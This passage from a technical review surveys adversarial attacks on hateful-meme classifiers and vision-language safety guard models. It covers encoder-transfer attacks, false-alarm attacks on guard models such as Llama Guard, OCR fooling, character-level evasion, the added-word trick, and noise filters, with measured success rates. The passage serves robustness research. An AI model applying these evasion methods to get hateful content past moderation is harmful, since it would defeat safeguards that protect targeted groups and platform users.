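The attack can fail because the first stage finds a list that works alongside the original features, while the second stage tries to replace all of those features with copies of the list. The classifier may respond differently to a full set of copies. There may also be no image within the budget that produces the list. The extractor attack avoids both problems because its target features come from a real image and its loss uses the feature map, which the detector computes before non-max suppression.

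The 24% is therefore a lower bound, as Evtimov and colleagues point out. It doesn't show that extra knowledge hurts an attacker, because someone with full access also has the detector and could run the extractor attack. On memes with a suitable counterpart, that person could achieve at least the weaker attacker's 45%.

### From a public encoder to its fine-tuned descendants

Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about how much a developer protects a classifier by fine-tuning its public encoder. None of them tested memes.

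Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, found that fine-tuning gave little protection. The attacker chooses a "threat image", then trains a network to perturb other images so that the public encoder gives them almost the same features as the threat image. The method resembles the extractor attack on memes but uses the same threat image for every input. The attack succeeds when the final classifier assigns the perturbed image to the threat image's class.

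The researchers then fine-tuned six encoders together with new classification layers and repeated the attack. Average success ranged from 84% to 100%, depending on the encoder. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the fact that fine-tuning barely changed the encoders, because they were already close to convergence. The encoders were small networks, pre-trained on a standard collection of tiny pictures and fine-tuned to sort photographs into ten classes. Fine-tuning on a private dataset of memes might change an encoder much more.

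Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, compared light and heavy tuning. They built 352 image classifiers from 21 public encoders, some by training only the final layers on top of a frozen encoder and others by training all the weights. They then tested about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target models, with both models in each pair built from the same encoder.

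Attacks designed on surrogates worked almost as well as full-access attacks when the target's encoder was frozen, but they were much weaker when the developer had trained all the weights. In that case, knowing other details of the training hardly helped. Across all the pairs, not knowing which kind of tuning the target had received weakened the attacks most. Not knowing the training dataset came second, and not knowing the number of final layers mattered least.

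Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the public encoder and pushes an image's features away from their original values. It transferred better than almost all the surrogate attacks. In a separate test with one encoder, it did about as well as surrogates trained with the target's dataset and tuning method. Those surrogates had started from the same public encoder, so the test shows only that the other details add little for an attacker who already has the encoder.

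They also report that the encoder attack beat a strong attack that queries the target, but they allowed the query-based attack only 10 queries per image. They say such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

Fine-tuning for a different task can greatly weaken transfer. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, tested attacks between CLIP and DenseCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to detect objects. They used PGD with ε at 8/255 and measured how often CLIP ranked the right caption first for an image.

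| Model used to design the attack | CLIP: right caption ranked first | DenseCLIP: detection score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.24% | 24.0 |
| CLIP | 0.1% | 20.3 |
| DenseCLIP | 42.08% | 0.0 |

Each attack almost completely disabled the model it was designed on but had little effect on the other. Perturbations designed on public CLIP lowered DenseCLIP's detection score by only about 15%. SGA, an earlier attack designed to transfer between vision-language models, lowered it only slightly further, to 18.8.

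Liu and colleagues found that the two models' gradients often pointed in different directions, so cosθ in the transfer formula was often small or negative. They developed a combined attack that reduced DenseCLIP's score to 5.1 while still disabling CLIP, within the same total budget. But this attack computes gradients through both models, so an outsider with only the public version of CLIP couldn't use it.

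The three studies are compatible if transfer depends on how much fine-tuning changed the encoder's responses. Fine-tuning changed them little in the experiments by Lei and colleagues, whereas DenseCLIP had learned a new task and gained new components. Meme classifiers such as MemeCLIP and GatedCLIP keep CLIP frozen, so they most resemble the targets on which Arakelyan and colleagues found strong transfer. But they also read the text, which could keep some answers correct after an image attack. These results don't show whether transfer would be strong or weak for a meme classifier with a privately fine-tuned encoder.

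### Guard models with different encoders

Transfer was far weaker between guard models from different families. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked four guard models: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They altered safe images so that a guard model would label them unsafe and block requests from ordinary users who had downloaded the images.

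The attacker in this study has the full weights of one guard model but doesn't know what text a user will submit with the image. The attack uses PGD with a two-part loss. One part moves the image's features towards those of a varied set of unsafe images, and the other raises the probability that the guard model outputs "unsafe" for a set of sample prompts. The researchers sampled 100 everyday photographs from each of two datasets, kept those that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe, and tested the altered versions with new, realistic prompts. The default perturbation budget was 16/255.

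Attack success rates ranged from 75.6% to 85.9% on the model used to design the perturbation and from 0.7% to 3.7% on the other three models. For example, images designed against Llama Guard fooled LLaVA-Guard 0.9% of the time and Qwen-Guard 3.7%.

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' distinct vision encoders, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since the guard models also differ in their language models and training data. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) offers some support for the explanation. It compared attention maps and found that one encoder spread its attention over several regions of an image while another concentrated on a few patches. A perturbation designed for one encoder may therefore miss the areas that matter to another. The paper found a similar mismatch between an encoder on its own and the complete vision-language model LLaVA, so even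 the right encoder is an imperfect guide to the model's final answer.

An attacker could achieve higher transfer rates than these. Shi and colleagues considered low transfer desirable, because their hypothetical attacker might be a rival company that doesn't want the altered images to disrupt its own guard model. They used gradients from a single guard model for each perturbation, and their loss did not encourage transfer to others. An attacker who wanted transfer could average the gradients of several models, as Evtimov and colleagues did. Researchers have also designed attacks specifically to transfer, including *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), which targets CLIP encoders and has implications for the large vision-language models built on them.

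The choice of guard models also matters. Llama Guard 3 Vision and Qwen-Guard, for instance, come from separate families of vision-language models. The experiment doesn't show how well attacks would transfer between two guard models that share an encoder, or between a public guard model and a privately fine-tuned version of it.

One of Shi and colleagues' comparison methods is closer to an attack with partial knowledge. It matches the features of a safe image to those of a single unsafe image and, by their description, works only in the encoder's feature space. With the target's own encoder, it succeeded 52.7% to 59.2% of the time on one of the two photograph datasets, compared with 75.6% to 85.9% for the full method. An attacker with only the right vision encoder could therefore cause many false alarms, much as the extractor attacker could flip many labels on Hateful Memes.

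These rates may not apply to attacks that make hateful posts look safe. Shi and colleagues note that a strong unsafe signal in either the image or the text tends to make a guard model reject the whole input. An attacker trying to cause a false alarm can therefore concentrate on the image, but the model may still reject a hateful meme because of its text, even if the altered image looks harmless.

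### Pipelines that change the image first

In a working system, a perturbation may have to pass through other software before it reaches the model it was designed for. Collado and Stangl (2024) studied this problem in *Keep on Swimming*, using a system that reads cheques with two models. The first model finds the handwritten amount and crops the image around it, and the second reads the number. The attacker wants the system to read a different amount, but can compute gradients only for the second model.

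If an attacker designs a perturbation on the cropped area and pastes it back into the full image, the altered pixels may cause the first model to crop slightly differently. The second model then receives a shifted version of the perturbation, which may no longer work.

After every few gradient steps, Collado and Stangl's method pastes the altered area back into the cheque and runs the first model again to check whether the crop has moved. If it has, the attack continues from the new crop. They compared this method with the obvious approach and with one that averages gradients over ten random crops.

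| Method | Success on 20 attempts | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the second model and paste the result back | 5% | 50 seconds |
| Average over random crops | 25% | 375 seconds |
| Check the crop and continue | 80% | 85 seconds |

These percentages represent 1, 5 and 16 successes in only 20 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain. The gap between the first and last methods is still too large to plausibly be due to chance.

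The attacker in this experiment had more help than the phrase "partial knowledge" might suggest. Collado and Stangl computed gradients through the actual image encoder of the target's second model. They say a substitute would work but didn't test one, so the 80% doesn't include any loss from imperfect transfer. The attacker must also be able to see how the first model crops each new version of the image, and none of the partial-knowledge attackers in the meme experiments had that kind of feedback.

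OCR is a similar early stage in meme moderation, though Evtimov and colleagues did not include it in their experiments. In a system that reads the caption from the altered image, the perturbation might also cause OCR errors, which could help or hinder the attack.

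## Attacks on the text and on both channels

An attacker's options for changing a meme's text depend on how the caption reaches the classifier. A caption typed into a text field goes straight to the tokenizer, while one printed in the image has to pass through OCR first.

Some changes work on only one of these routes. *When Vision Fails* (2023) describes earlier work in which Boucher and colleagues altered the Unicode encoding of toxic text so that it looked the same to readers but fooled detection software. Printing such text in an image would remove the altered encoding, because an image keeps only the shapes of the letters. *When Vision Fails* instead uses diacritical marks, such as accents, which remain visible in an image.

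| Change | Caption supplied as text | Caption read by OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that look the same but have different codes | Changes the text features | Usually lost in printing |
| Misspellings, accents and unusual fonts | Changes the text features | Depends on what the OCR outputs |
| Blur or specks over the printed words | No effect on the text features | Can change the text features |

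### Editing the characters

Evtimov and colleagues supplied the caption as text. Their edits include typos, emojis, split words, decorative fonts, and letters swapped for random letters or other Unicode characters. People can usually recover the intended word, but the tokenizer may break the altered version into unfamiliar fragments. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) notes that accidental typos can also change how a model splits and represents familiar words.

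An attacker with no model to consult has to make these edits at random. One who has a model can look for the most damaging edits, though not by gradient descent on the caption itself, because text consists of discrete characters. Evtimov and colleagues used a guided beam search:

1. Generate many variants of the caption, each with one small random edit.
2. Discard any variant whose edit distance from the original exceeds a limit.
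3. Run the rest through a classifier and rank them by how far its confidence in the correct label falls.
4. Stop if a variant changes the label. Otherwise, keep the best few and repeat the process on those.

With full access, the attacker ranks the variants with the target itself. With dataset access, the attacker ranks them with another multimodal classifier.

The paper lists edit limits of 0.07, 0.2 and 0.5 for light, medium and heavy edits. It doesn't give a unit, but the values make sense as shares of the caption's length. "My baking career starts today" has 29 characters, so the limits would allow 2, 5 or 14 character changes.

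| Attacker | How the attacker chooses edits | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Guided search on the target | 25–30% |
| Dataset access | Guided search on a surrogate | 16–19% |
| No access, light edits | At random, with the same maximum edit distance as the guided search | 9–15% |
| No access, heavy corruption | At random, with no limit | 25–30% |

Dataset access therefore helped only a little. Part of the gain may come from making more edits rather than better ones. The light random edits were probably smaller on average than the guided search's edits, because they matched only its maximum size, and the researchers used a separate medium setting to match its average size.

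On the other hand, the search may understate what an attacker with the dataset could do, because it stops as soon as the surrogate changes its label. With images, taking more steps after that point can improve transfer. If the same is true of text, continuing the search would flip more of the target's answers.

Heavy random corruption flipped about as many answers as the full-access search. It shows roughly what happens when the caption carries no information, though it isn't a genuine attack because people can't read the result. A flip rate of 25% to 30% seems low for classifiers that Evtimov and colleagues describe as heavily dependent on text, possibly because a classifier without usable text gives nearly every meme the same label. If that label is "benign", every benign meme it had labelled correctly stays correct, and only the hateful memes it had caught can flip. The overall flip rate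 could then be modest even though the classifier misses almost all hateful memes. The paper gives no separate rates for the two classes, so its results can't confirm this.

Attacks on text-only detectors have reached higher success rates. Kahu and Ahuja (2025) report in *All You Need is "Leet"* that their best perturbation evaded detection for 86.8% of hateful text. This figure covers only hateful text, whereas Evtimov and colleagues counted classification flips in both directions. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites studies in which typos and typographic tricks evaded deployed text moderation systems.

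In experiments by Evtimov and colleagues where the attacker had access to the dataset, image changes flipped 44% of answers and text changes flipped 16–19%. The image attack could follow gradients and had a generous pixel budget, while the text attack had to search by trial and error. A pixel budget and an edit distance also have no common unit, so the gap doesn't show that the classifiers rely more on the image.

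### Making OCR misread the caption

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program. To mislead a text classifier that received Tesseract's output, they first found word replacements that would change its answer. They then altered the pixels of the original words so that Tesseract would output the replacements. The altered image x′ minimises:

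c · L(f(x′), t′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

Here f is the OCR model and t′ is the text the attacker wants it to output. The loss L is small when the model outputs that text, the second term keeps the pixel changes small, and c sets the balance between them. In a test on IMDB film reviews, a sentiment classifier labelled all the selected reviews correctly before the attack and all of them wrongly after it. The attack could succeed without Tesseract's output matching the planned text exactly.

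This attacker had the full OCR system and the text classifier behind it. The altered images did not work on other OCR programs. One of them, OCRopus, turns every pixel black or white before reading, which removes almost all of the perturbation. An older version of Tesseract first cuts the line into single letters. Knowing exactly which OCR program a platform runs could therefore be as useful to an attacker as knowing its object detector, if the program is public. Attackers may not always need access to the model, since *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) lists a black-box attack on OCR among earlier work. Song and Shmatikov also worked with plain printed text, which is easier to read than a caption laid over a photograph.

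An attacker needs much less knowledge to make OCR fail than to make it output a chosen word. To make it fail, Aggarwal and colleagues either blurred the printed caption or located the rectangle around the text and scattered black and white pixels inside it. If the OCR software misreads a few letters, the text encoder receives misspellings the attacker didn't choose. If the software finds no text, the classifier has only the picture.

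Both methods also alter part of the image, so any drop in performance may come partly through the image encoder. Blurring lowered macro-F1 by up to 10% on HarMeme but by less than 2% on the other two datasets.

Total OCR failure would resemble the conditions in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026), which tested classifiers with less and less text available. MOMENTA, an existing classifier, had the highest score on COVID-19 memes when all the text was present, but its score fell sharply as text was removed. A model designed for missing text scored higher than MOMENTA when 70% or less of the text remained.

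Distorting a meme's text doesn't always help it evade moderation. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 5,000 memes covering 25 rhetorical devices and 10 target groups. Altered fonts and letter case were the largest source of false alarms for Qwen-3, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The researchers think the distortion obscures the harmless words but leaves the group's name recognisable, so the model treats the meme as hateful. By contrast, hateful memes that referred to a group in code often escaped detection. The researchers inferred these explanations from clusters of errors and did not test the same meme in two fonts.

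### The added word

The third text perturbation in Aggarwal and colleagues' study leaves the caption intact and adds the word "LOVE" at a random place in the meme, in a five-pixel font. The idea comes from *All You Need is "Love"*, in which Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) attacked seven text-only classifiers.

Their attack exploits an asymmetry between hateful and ordinary text. A hateful sentence makes an otherwise friendly message hateful, but friendly words may not make a hateful message any less so. A classifier that weighs all the words can still count the friendly ones as evidence against hate.

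In one version, Gröndahl and colleagues added between 10 and 50 unrelated words to the end of each hateful text. The words came either from a list of common English words or from the non-hateful part of the classifier's training data. Using the training data requires partial knowledge. For one word-based neural network, F1 on the hateful class fell from 0.70 to 0.27 with common words and to 0.15 with words from the training data. For the two character-based classifiers, using words from the training data instead of common words lowered F1 by only another 0.01 to 0.02.

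The version with "love" deletes every space in the original text and adds that one word at the end. A word-based classifier then recognises only "love", because the rest has become one long unknown word. All five word-based classifiers scored 0.00 or 0.01 under this attack. The two character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, since most letter sequences were still there. The paper labels these scores as macro-F1, but they are probably F1 for the hateful class. A macro-F1 of zero would require every answer to be wrong, and the paper elsewhere gives 0.75 as the hateful-class score for both character-based models.

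The same trick worked on Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity scorer. Nine insulting sentences that had scored between 0.88 and 0.99 scored 0.37 or less.

The meme version was far weaker and never lowered macro-F1 by more than 0.5%. Aggarwal and colleagues kept the added word but left out the deletion of spaces, which caused much of the original attack's effect. Their classifiers also use tokenizers that split an unknown word into smaller pieces instead of discarding it.

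A simpler explanation is that the OCR software often missed such small letters. To test whether the effect was specific to "LOVE", the team repeated the experiment with "CARESS" and got the same results. This could mean that both words affect the classifier equally, or that the OCR software rarely read either of them. The paper doesn't report how often the software read the words.

A word added to an image can also affect the image encoder directly, without OCR. *SCAM* (2025) found that misleading words in a picture lowered the accuracy of vision-language models by 26 percentage points on average, and that CLIP was more susceptible than SigLIP, a similar encoder. The test measured how well the models recognised what a picture shows, not how well they detected hate. A word in a five-pixel font might also disappear when the system shrinks the image for the encoder.

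### Changing the image and the text together

Evtimov and colleagues also attacked both channels at once. They took the altered image and the altered caption that the same kind of attacker had produced separately, and combined them in one meme. They left the feature-extractor attacker out of this test because it has no equivalent text attack.

With dataset access only, the joint attack flipped 73% of correct answers for ConcatBERT and 67% for the version of MMBT with grid features. Random guessing would flip only 50%, so the attack steered these classifiers towards the wrong label.

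The joint rates are higher than the separate attacks would suggest. With dataset access, image changes flipped 44% of answers on average and text changes at most 19%. If the two worked independently, together they would flip:

1 − (1 − 0.44) × (1 − 0.19) = 0.55

Even if no meme was vulnerable to both changes, the total would be only 63%. So some memes must have withstood each change alone but not both together, unless the image attack worked much better on these two classifiers than its 44% average. Evtimov and colleagues say that neither classifier stood out under attacks on a single channel.

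Simple addition can produce such an effect. Suppose a meme scores 1.0 above the threshold for "hateful", and an attacker can lower the score by 0.7 by changing the image and by 0.5 by changing the caption. Neither change alone flips the label, but together they lower the score by 1.2, which is enough to flip it.

This could happen with any type of fusion, so it doesn't explain why these two classifiers suffered most. The designs of the six classifiers offer some clues:

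| Classifier | Image features | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | Grid | Averages the features, then a small network |
| ConcatBERT | Grid | Joins the features end to end, then a small network |
| MMBT-Grid | Grid | Multimodal transformer |
| MMBT-Region | Region | Multimodal transformer |
| VisualBERT | Region | Multimodal transformer |
| VisualBERT with multimodal pretraining | Region | Multimodal transformer |

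The two versions of MMBT share a transformer design but use different image features, and only the version with grid features was among the worst affected. This suggests that grid features make a model more vulnerable, perhaps because they are easier to attack with gradients. But Late Fusion also uses grid features and was less affected than ConcatBERT, which differs from it mainly in joining the features instead of averaging them. Joining may give changes in each channel a more direct path to the score, while averaging may let them partly cancel out, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

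Each of these explanations depends on a single pair of models. The comparison includes no classifier that joins region features end to end, so the effects of fusion and image features are hard to separate. The choice of surrogate could also matter, but the paper describes it only as a similar multimodal model.

Sampling error in the test memes is a smaller problem. ConcatBERT labelled about 590 test memes correctly, so the 73% has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. But retraining the same six designs could still change their order. Evtimov and colleagues write only that the joint results "may suggest" greater vulnerability in these designs, and one of their main findings is that vulnerability doesn't really depend on the type of fusion.

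### Coordinated attacks with a surrogate

More recent attacks use the surrogate to guide changes to the image and text together. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) traces this approach to Co-Attack in 2022, which required full access, and SGA in 2023, which was designed to transfer to other models. According to *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026), SGA changes the text, then the image, then the text again.

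Coordinating changes to the image and text has a drawback when the attacker gets no feedback from the target. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) argues that the close link between image and text features makes these changes more likely to fit the surrogate model's quirks.

*Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses one surrogate, trained to turn an image and a question into features similar to those of the correct answer. The attack changes both the image and the question to push these features away from the answer's, using gradients from the same objective. Because text is discrete, it optimises a probability for each possible token and samples a question from the result. Two penalties discourage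 questions that are ungrammatical or drift from the original meaning.

Without feedback from the target models, the attack changed 94.3% of ViLT's correct answers, 91.0% of BLIP's and 80.4% of GIT's. On a visual reasoning task, the rates were 73.3%, 58.5% and 54.5%.

These figures probably overstate the threat to a meme classifier. An attack on question answering succeeds if it produces any wrong answer, whereas a hateful meme has to receive one particular label. The highest rate is also against ViLT, the target most like the surrogate, which has the same basic architecture.

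The newest attack of this type, from *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaces one word and changes each pixel by at most 2/255, less than a tenth of the change that Evtimov and colleagues allowed. For the text, it tries substitutions at every position and picks the one that most reduces the caption's similarity to the whole image and to five overlapping crops. For the image, it combines gradients from earlier steps to find new directions, so the perturbation depends less on the surrogate's latest gradient.

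Shen and colleagues measured how often the attack stopped a model from ranking the correct caption or image first. They also ran each half of the attack alone, with a version of CLIP as the surrogate and a model called TCL as the target. The fourth column below is based on the same independence calculation as before.

| Task | Image change only | Text change only | Expected if independent | Both changes |
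|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the caption for an image | 13.9% | 20.1% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| Find the image for a caption | 18.7% | 40.4% | 51.5% | 53.0% |

The joint attack did only slightly better than two independent changes would. Changing the text was also more effective than changing the image, the reverse of what Evtimov and colleagues found. With such a small pixel budget, replacing a single word can do more damage than the image perturbation, so which channel seems weaker depends heavily on how much the attacker is allowed to change in the experiment.

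Transfer varied widely with the choice of models. Attacks designed on one version of CLIP succeeded about 84% of the time against another version, but only 32% and 50% of the time, depending on the task, against a model called ALBEF. Attacks designed on ALBEF succeeded 62% and 70% of the time against the first version of CLIP. An attacker who knows which family of models the target belongs to therefore has a considerable advantage.

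The attacker may not need to design a new perturbation for each post. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a surrogate model to learn one image perturbation and one replacement word to use across many inputs.

None of these coordinated attacks targeted a hateful-meme classifier. They mostly work by breaking the match between an image and its text, which could hide hate that depends on the combination, as in the skunk meme. But a mismatched caption isn't necessarily benign, since it may still contain a slur. Shen and colleagues' attack succeeded almost every time on the model used to design it. A moderation classifier built on a frozen public CLIP would therefore probably receive badly distorted features, but its private layers would not necessarily label them "benign".

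## Simple image noise and the measured fall in macro-F1

An attacker with no surrogate model can still make a meme grainy or jittery in an ordinary image editor. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how such changes affect three classifiers, and their study is the main evidence on how far macro-F1 falls when the attacker knows only that the system reads an image and its text.

### Nine altered copies of each test set

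Two of the classifiers, UNITER and VisualBERT, are early-fusion transformers with region features. The third concatenates text features from RoBERTa with image features from ResNet and passes them through a small network. The team trained the classifiers on unaltered memes from Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI, then made nine altered copies of each test set.

Three of the alterations target the text: the added word "LOVE", a blurred caption, and specks inside the rectangle around the caption. Five cover the whole image: weak and strong salt-and-pepper noise, a newsprint pattern, and weak and strong pixel spreading. The last combines the added word with salt-and-pepper noise. Google's OCR then read every copy again.

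### How the noise works

Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, give the usual formula, in which p is the noise density:

- with probability p/2, the value becomes 0
- with probability p/2, the value becomes 255
- with probability 1 − p, the value stays the same

On a scale from 0 to 1, a value v therefore changes by an average of p/2 × v + p/2 × (1 − v), which equals p/2 for any image. At a density of 14%, the average change is 0.07. This is less than the 0.1 that Evtimov and colleagues allowed for every pixel in their gradient attacks, but it is concentrated in a few pixels that change a lot.

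The Newsprint filter in GIMP, the free image editor the team used, imitates the dots of a printed newspaper. According to GIMP's *Newsprint* page, the filter lays a grid over the image and replaces each cell with a single spot whose size matches the cell's darkness. If an 8-by-8-pixel cell were a uniform light grey, 25% of the way to black, 16 of its pixels would become black and 48 white. The tone looks the same from a distance, but any detail smaller than a cell is lost, including thin strokes in the lettering.

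Spreading swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour within a distance the user sets. According to GIMP's *Spread* page, the filter adds no new colour and works on colour transitions, not plain areas. A clear sky therefore looks unchanged, while outlines and printed letters become ragged.

None of these filters uses the classifier's weights or outputs, so the attacker doesn't compute a gradient. Random changes rarely line up with the gradient, so the filters probably work by damaging edges and textures that the encoders and the OCR software need.

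Hosseini and colleagues had already shown that this kind of noise could disrupt a commercial service. They raised the noise density in steps of 5% until Google's image-analysis service gave completely different labels. This took an average density of 14.25% across 100 photographs, and never more than 35%. In their example of an image with text, the service found no text at 35%, though people could read it easily. Their attacker needed no knowledge of the model but could query it after each step. Aggarwal and colleagues chose their noise settings in advance and call them "low" and "high" without giving densities or distances, so the strength of the noise is hard to compare across studies.

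### The measured falls

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean macro-F1 | Worst fall | Alteration responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | UNITER | 84.99 | 6.81 | Newsprint |
| MAMI | VisualBERT | 85.00 | 8.57 | Newsprint |
| MAMI | RoBERTa+ResNet | 85.50 | 16.47 | Added word plus noise |
| Hateful Memes | UNITER | 63.53 | 3.29 | Newsprint |
| Hateful Memes | VisualBERT | 60.88 | 6.65 | Strong spreading |
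| Hateful Memes | RoBERTa+ResNet | 63.10 | 3.92 | Strong salt-and-pepper |
| HarMeme | UNITER | 78.51 | 27.66 | Strong spreading |
| HarMeme | VisualBERT | 75.57 | 28.20 | Strong spreading |
| HarMeme | RoBERTa+ResNet | 73.67 | 25.44 | Strong spreading |

Even weak spreading lowered the three classifiers' macro-F1 by 11.54 to 16.56 points on HarMeme, compared with at most 2.34 on the other two datasets. The paper doesn't explain the difference. HarMeme classifiers may depend on visual details that spreading destroys. When Pramanick and colleagues examined a VisualBERT model trained on HarMeme, they found that Donald Trump's face pushed it towards "very harmful", even on a harmless meme. A classifier that relies on such a shortcut would lose it if the face became unrecognisable. HarMeme's lettering may also have been easier to spoil, since GIMP measures spreading in pixels and the same distance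 does more damage to small letters.

The fall of 16.47 on MAMI is odd. The added word alone lowered RoBERTa+ResNet's macro-F1 by only 0.11, and salt-and-pepper noise alone lowered it by 6.10 at the weak setting and 5.11 at the strong one. The two changes would have to interact strongly to produce a fall of 16.47, yet combining them had no similar effect on this classifier on the other datasets. On HarMeme the combination lowered macro-F1 by 4.98, less than the 8.27 for strong noise alone. The paper doesn't specify the noise density in the combined version, so it may have been different. It is risky to conclude from one result of this size, with no obvious mechanism, that joint attacks are especially dangerous for this design.

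Averaged over all nine alterations, the falls ranged from 0.82 for UNITER on Hateful Memes to 9.94 for UNITER on HarMeme. These averages understate what an attacker could achieve by choosing a good alteration, because they include several that did almost nothing. The worst falls overstate it, because an attacker who can't query the classifier doesn't know in advance which alteration will work best, and the largest of nine results is partly due to chance. An attacker who always used strong spreading would have caused falls of 4.20 to 8.78 on MAMI and 2.70 to 6.65 on Hateful Memes, as well as the large ones on HarMeme.

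The abstract reports a drop "as high as 10%" for certain attacks, but this is not the worst result in the study, since the results table goes up to 28.20. The 10% most likely comes from the largest of the nine averages, 9.94. Blurring the caption also lowered UNITER's macro-F1 on HarMeme by 9.99, but this wasn't the largest fall for any single attack, so "as high as" would be a strange way to describe it.

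Macro-F1 rose in nine of the 27 results for text alterations. The largest increase was 2.90, for VisualBERT on HarMeme with the added word. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the training data may already have contained similar distortions. That could explain why a classifier still works on a blurred caption, but it less easily explains why the classifier would score higher than on the original. The whole-image alterations lowered the score in all 45 cases.

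### Points or percentages

Aggarwal and colleagues' numbers fit better if the fall of 27.66 is in macro-F1 points, which would take UNITER's score on HarMeme from 78.51 to 50.85. However, they describe the figures as the "percentage difference" before and after the attack, which sounds like a percentage of the original score. A 27.66% fall would leave UNITER at about 56.8.

The evidence comes from another table in the paper, which covers versions of UNITER hardened against attack. For each alteration, it lists two differences:

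x = attacked score without hardening − attacked score with hardening

y = attacked score with hardening − clean score without hardening

If x and y are plain subtractions, adding them cancels the hardened score, so x + y should equal the original fall with a minus sign. For the blurred caption on HarMeme, one hardened version has x = −0.34 and y = −10.81, which imply a fall of 11.15. The main table lists 9.99, which is 1.16 smaller. For strong spreading, the sum implies a fall of 28.82 and the table lists 27.66, which is also 1.16 smaller.

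The same gap appears for every alteration on HarMeme, except where the paper lists y as zero because the hardened model did at least as well as the original. The corresponding gaps are 0.59 on MAMI and 0.07 on Hateful Memes, where the sums imply slightly smaller falls than the main table. The sums in the row of averages match the main table exactly.

The gap would be constant if the team had subtracted a slightly different clean score in the second table, perhaps from another training run. If the figures were relative percentages, the gap would usually vary. For instance, if the team had divided by that different clean score, the gap on HarMeme would be about a fifth smaller for strong spreading than for blurring. Relative percentages would give a constant gap only if every figure in both tables had the same denominator, which seems an unlikely way to calculate them.

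Later work also uses "%" for plain differences. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) repeats the strong salt-and-pepper test with a newer model. Its table heading has a percent sign, but the table lists a fall in macro-F1 from 68.24 to 67.70 as 0.54, which is the difference in points. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Aggarwal and colleagues don't give the scores after each attack, but points are the better reading, and the comparisons below use them.

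### How close the classifiers came to guessing

A fall of 6.65 points means more for a classifier that starts at 61 than for one that starts at 85. A fairer comparison is the share of the classifier's margin over a coin toss that the attack removes:

share lost = fall / (clean score − coin-toss score)

Labelling memes by coin toss would give a macro-F1 of 50 on MAMI and Hateful Memes. On HarMeme it would give 48.9 if 124 of the 354 test memes are harmful, which is the count in both Pramanick and colleagues and *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023). Aggarwal and colleagues report a lower share, which would imply only about 93 harmful memes.

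With the better-documented count, the worst alteration for each classifier removed these shares of its margin:

| Dataset | UNITER | VisualBERT | RoBERTa+ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | 19% | 24% | 46% |
| Hateful Memes | 24% | 61% | 30% |
| HarMeme | 93% | 106% | 103% |

On HarMeme, UNITER's margin over a coin toss fell from almost 30 points to 2, and the other two classifiers ended slightly below a coin toss. If only 93 test memes were harmful, UNITER would still have lost 88% of its margin. VisualBERT lost 61% of its margin on Hateful Memes, although it fell by fewer points than any of the three classifiers did on MAMI. If the table lists relative percentages rather than points, UNITER lost about 73% of its margin on HarMeme and VisualBERT lost about 37% on Hateful Memes.

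A score near the coin-toss level doesn't mean that the classifier is guessing at random. For UNITER under strong spreading on HarMeme, these two outcomes would both give a macro-F1 of about 50.9:

| | Harmful memes caught, of 124 | Harmless memes flagged, of 230 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels most memes harmless | 19 | 16 | 66% |
| Labels memes almost at random | 66 | 112 | 52% |

These outcomes would affect a platform very differently. In the first, the classifier misses 85% of the harmful memes but wrongly flags few harmless ones. In the second, it catches more than half of the harmful memes but also flags nearly half of the harmless ones. The paper reports only macro-F1, so we can't tell from its results which outcome is closer to what happened.

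In the benchmark results of Pramanick and colleagues, a text-only BERT model scored 66.25 on the same test set, and four image-only models scored between about 62 and 64. Under strong spreading, all three classifiers that use both image and text scored between 47 and 51. If spreading had made the picture useless but left the caption intact, a classifier could have ignored the picture and done considerably better. Either the OCR text was damaged as well, or the distorted image features misled the classifiers.

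### Which channel the noise damages

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that image-based attacks are, on average, always more severe than text-based ones. For every classifier and dataset, the average fall from the five whole-image alterations was indeed larger than the average from the three text alterations. But the rule doesn't hold for individual attacks. On HarMeme, blurring the caption did more damage than newsprint to all three classifiers:

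| Alteration on HarMeme | UNITER | VisualBERT | RoBERTa+ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred caption | 9.99 | 9.42 | 5.09 |
| Specks on the caption only | 3.89 | 2.24 | −2.84 |
| Newsprint | 7.86 | 7.52 | 4.58 |
| Strong salt-and-pepper, whole image | 16.62 | 12.02 | 8.27 |

(The negative number is an improvement.)

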